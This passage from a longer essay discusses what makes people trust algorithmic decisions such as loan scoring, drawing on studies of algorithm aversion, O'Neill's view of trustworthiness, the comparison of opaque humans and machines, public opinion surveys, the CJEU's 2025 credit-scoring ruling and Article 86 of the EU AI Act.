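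Ashoori and Weisz compared training by data scientists with automatic training, so their study can't show whether people prefer researchers to companies. The type of training mattered mainly when the AI made the decision alone. In that case, human training raised ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but it made no difference to trustworthiness when a person had the final say. They conclude that people want a human somewhere in the process.

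### A little control

People often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were much more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, so people seem to have wanted some control but not necessarily much. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the algorithm again.

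A tight limit on adjustments costs little accuracy even if people use it badly. If a person can move each forecast by at most m, then

new error ≤ old error + m

If people can adjust a forecast by at most 2 points, one that is 12 points too low will end up between 10 and 14 points too low. When someone rejects the algorithm and guesses alone, nothing limits the error in this way.

Being able to adjust a model's output gives people a reason to accept the model without knowing how it works. But a company could let users make small adjustments to a bad model just to make them feel better about it, as it could with a soothing explanation. The user who has this control also may not be the person the decision affects. A loan officer might feel more comfortable with a model if she could change each score by a few points, but the applicant benefits only if the officer changes the right scores. For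 the applicant, control would mean being able to correct errors in the file or appeal to someone who could change the result.

### Openness and honesty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long doubted that transparency produces trust. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, she observed that public institutions had become far more open while trust in them seemed to have declined. She argued that this was because deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Publishing information ends secrecy, but the information can still mislead, and people may be less candid when they know everyone will read what they write. Readers also face so much material that they can't work out which parts to believe.

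O'Neill therefore thinks the aim should be trustworthiness, which she takes to consist of competence, honesty and reliability. She also thinks ordinary people should have evidence of it that they can judge. In a 2013 talk she gave the example of a shop that lets her return socks without questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her.

Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 applicants a year and promises $500 to anyone it has wrongly rejected. If 1% of the rejections are wrong and all those applicants claim, the promise costs $50,000. If 20% are wrong, it costs $1 million. A bank that knew its model was bad would be reluctant to make this promise, so the promise gives applicants some reason to trust the model without seeing it. But the promise costs any bank little if applicants can't find out that they were wrongly rejected, and they may need an explanation to find out.

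Von Eschenbach claims in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that trust requires transparency. This is compatible with O'Neill's view that transparency is not enough for trust, since it could still be necessary. If he means openness about calculations, the evidence from Vienna counts against his claim, because the calculations made little difference to the residents. They did need to know who had made the tool. If that counts as transparency, his claim is much easier to believe, but it no longer supports a demand to see inside the model.

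### Opaque people and opaque machines

Judges, doctors and loan officers can't show anyone how their brains work, yet people accept their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans can be. When a judge justifies a sentence, she gives reasons that other people can weigh, such as the seriousness of the crime. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should be explained at the same level, and that some proposed regulations would require more than is necessary or helpful.

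People seem to overestimate how well they understand human experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read that either a person or an algorithm would judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in a scan or choose whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, they thought they understood the person's method better. Other participants first had to explain how the decision would be made, the exercise that exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. They rated their understanding lower for both the person and the algorithm, but the drop was larger for the person, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

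Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume that an expert's mind works like their own. When participants thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they rated their understanding of the radiologist lower. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm didn't lower their ratings of how well they understood it, presumably because they hadn't assumed much similarity.

The argument against a double standard has two steps:

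1. People are opaque, but transparent enough for society to let them make important decisions.
2. If that much transparency is enough for people, it is enough for machines.

The experiments support the first step, but Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject the conclusion. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than humans. Such a standard could plausibly apply to self-driving cars. Saying that a human driver was trying to get past the queue might adequately explain the driver's behaviour, but engineers couldn't use that kind of explanation to repair a car.

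The second step also overlooks how many people a single model can judge. Suppose that 5% of loan officers are prejudiced against the self-employed. If a self-employed applicant goes to two officers at random, the chance that both are prejudiced is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If every bank uses the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has this prejudice, the chance that she meets it twice is also 5%, because the second bank gives her the same answer as the first. That is 20 times as high as it would be if the banks judged her independently.

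That is a good reason to check a widely used model more strictly than any one officer, but a weaker reason to demand an explanation of how it works. Machines are easier than people to hold to a high standard in one respect. A bank can change "self-employed" to "employed" on thousands of old applications and see whether the model's scores rise. It couldn't do this with an officer, who would soon notice.

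Young adds that people's trust in experts isn't based only on an illusion. A judge's success in a long and competitive career is some evidence that her decisions are sound, and Young thinks a solid track record would similarly reassure people about an algorithm. People can also appeal against a judge's decision, and they may accept opaque human decisions partly because they know what to do when one is wrong.

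### What people say would make them comfortable

Most people favour transparency when researchers ask them about it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found, in seven studies with 2,475 people, that participants valued interpretability whether the AI was more or less accurate and whether or not it acted alone. They thought it mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but under those same conditions they put accuracy first if they couldn't have both.

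When people have time to discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, their preference can depend on what the model is used for. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in health care. In the other scenarios, they valued explainability at least as much, partly because an explanation could help people improve their prospects. Thirty-six people are too few to represent the country, but the distinction they drew matches the different needs of a patient and a rejected loan applicant.

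In a survey of the UK public published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in the previous survey, though it is easy to say yes to a law that doesn't exist yet. Majorities also wanted procedures for appeal and more information about how AI had contributed to decisions. People could choose several of these measures, so the survey doesn't show that they would give up explanations in return for laws.

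In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) suggest why regulation might matter so much. Most research on trust in AI studies people who knowingly use a particular system. But the public mostly encounters AI without choosing or even noticing it, and nobody could study every model that affects them. Knowles and Richards attribute public distrust to the lack of a developed regulatory system, and think that trust will require one that people can see working. Developers would document their models so that outside auditors could check them. The public would need good reason to trust the auditors, but wouldn't have to understand the documents. Transparency would therefore still have a role even if premise 2 fails for most people.

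Public attitudes toward AI have worsened as it has spread. *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The industry had hoped that wide use would lead to acceptance. MediaPost's *Everyone Says AI Trust Matters, But Almost Nobody Measures It* (2026) reports that people increasingly expect companies to explain what their systems are doing.

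Attitudes also differ greatly between countries. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), India and Nigeria rank highest both for trust in AI and for deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic rank low on both. Workers in India and Germany can use many of the same equally opaque models, so the difference must come largely from something other than opacity, perhaps what people expect AI to do for their careers or how much they trust the organisations that use it.

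### Explanations for people who want to complain

An explanation can be useful to someone who doesn't trust the model at all. Suppose a bank's model is 95% accurate and rejects an applicant because her file lists a $10,000 loan that she has already repaid. The model has worked as its designers intended, and its accuracy won't help her find the mistake. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with $10,000 less debt, she will probably guess what went wrong. She may trust the bank less, but she can get the decision changed.

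*Algorithmic Accountability* (Cech, 2023) builds on a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. He considers someone accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if they must explain and justify their conduct to it, the forum can question them and pass judgment, and they may face consequences. Explanation alone is therefore not enough for accountability, and a bank that explained every rejection but never reversed one would not be accountable, even though it was open.

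Cech applied these ideas to a system that Austria's public employment service used to profile unemployed people. He and his colleagues analysed more than 134 documents and found that both openness about the system as a whole and explanations of its results were lacking. A job seeker who distrusts the service can't switch to another, as a loan applicant can switch banks, so she needs a way to challenge its decisions more than a reason to feel comfortable with them.

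A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that public agencies should explain decisions made with AI to the same standard as any other decision. They would give their reasons in ordinary language, tell applicants how to appeal, and remain fully responsible for the outcome. On this view, citizens need the agency's reasons more than the model's mathematics, so demands for algorithmic transparency are misguided.

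The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria how it had reached that result. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

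The Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) might be enough. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

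The ruling requires the company to explain its decisions, but not to publish how its system works. The explanation is meant to help people contest decisions, which it can do whether or not it makes them trust the company.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful. The organisation using the system must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Data protection law mostly addresses decisions that a computer makes alone, but Article 86 also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision based on a model's output.

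It is unclear whether applicants can use the right yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether it is postponed too. Until that is settled, a rejected applicant can more safely rely on the data protection law that the Court interpreted in 2025.
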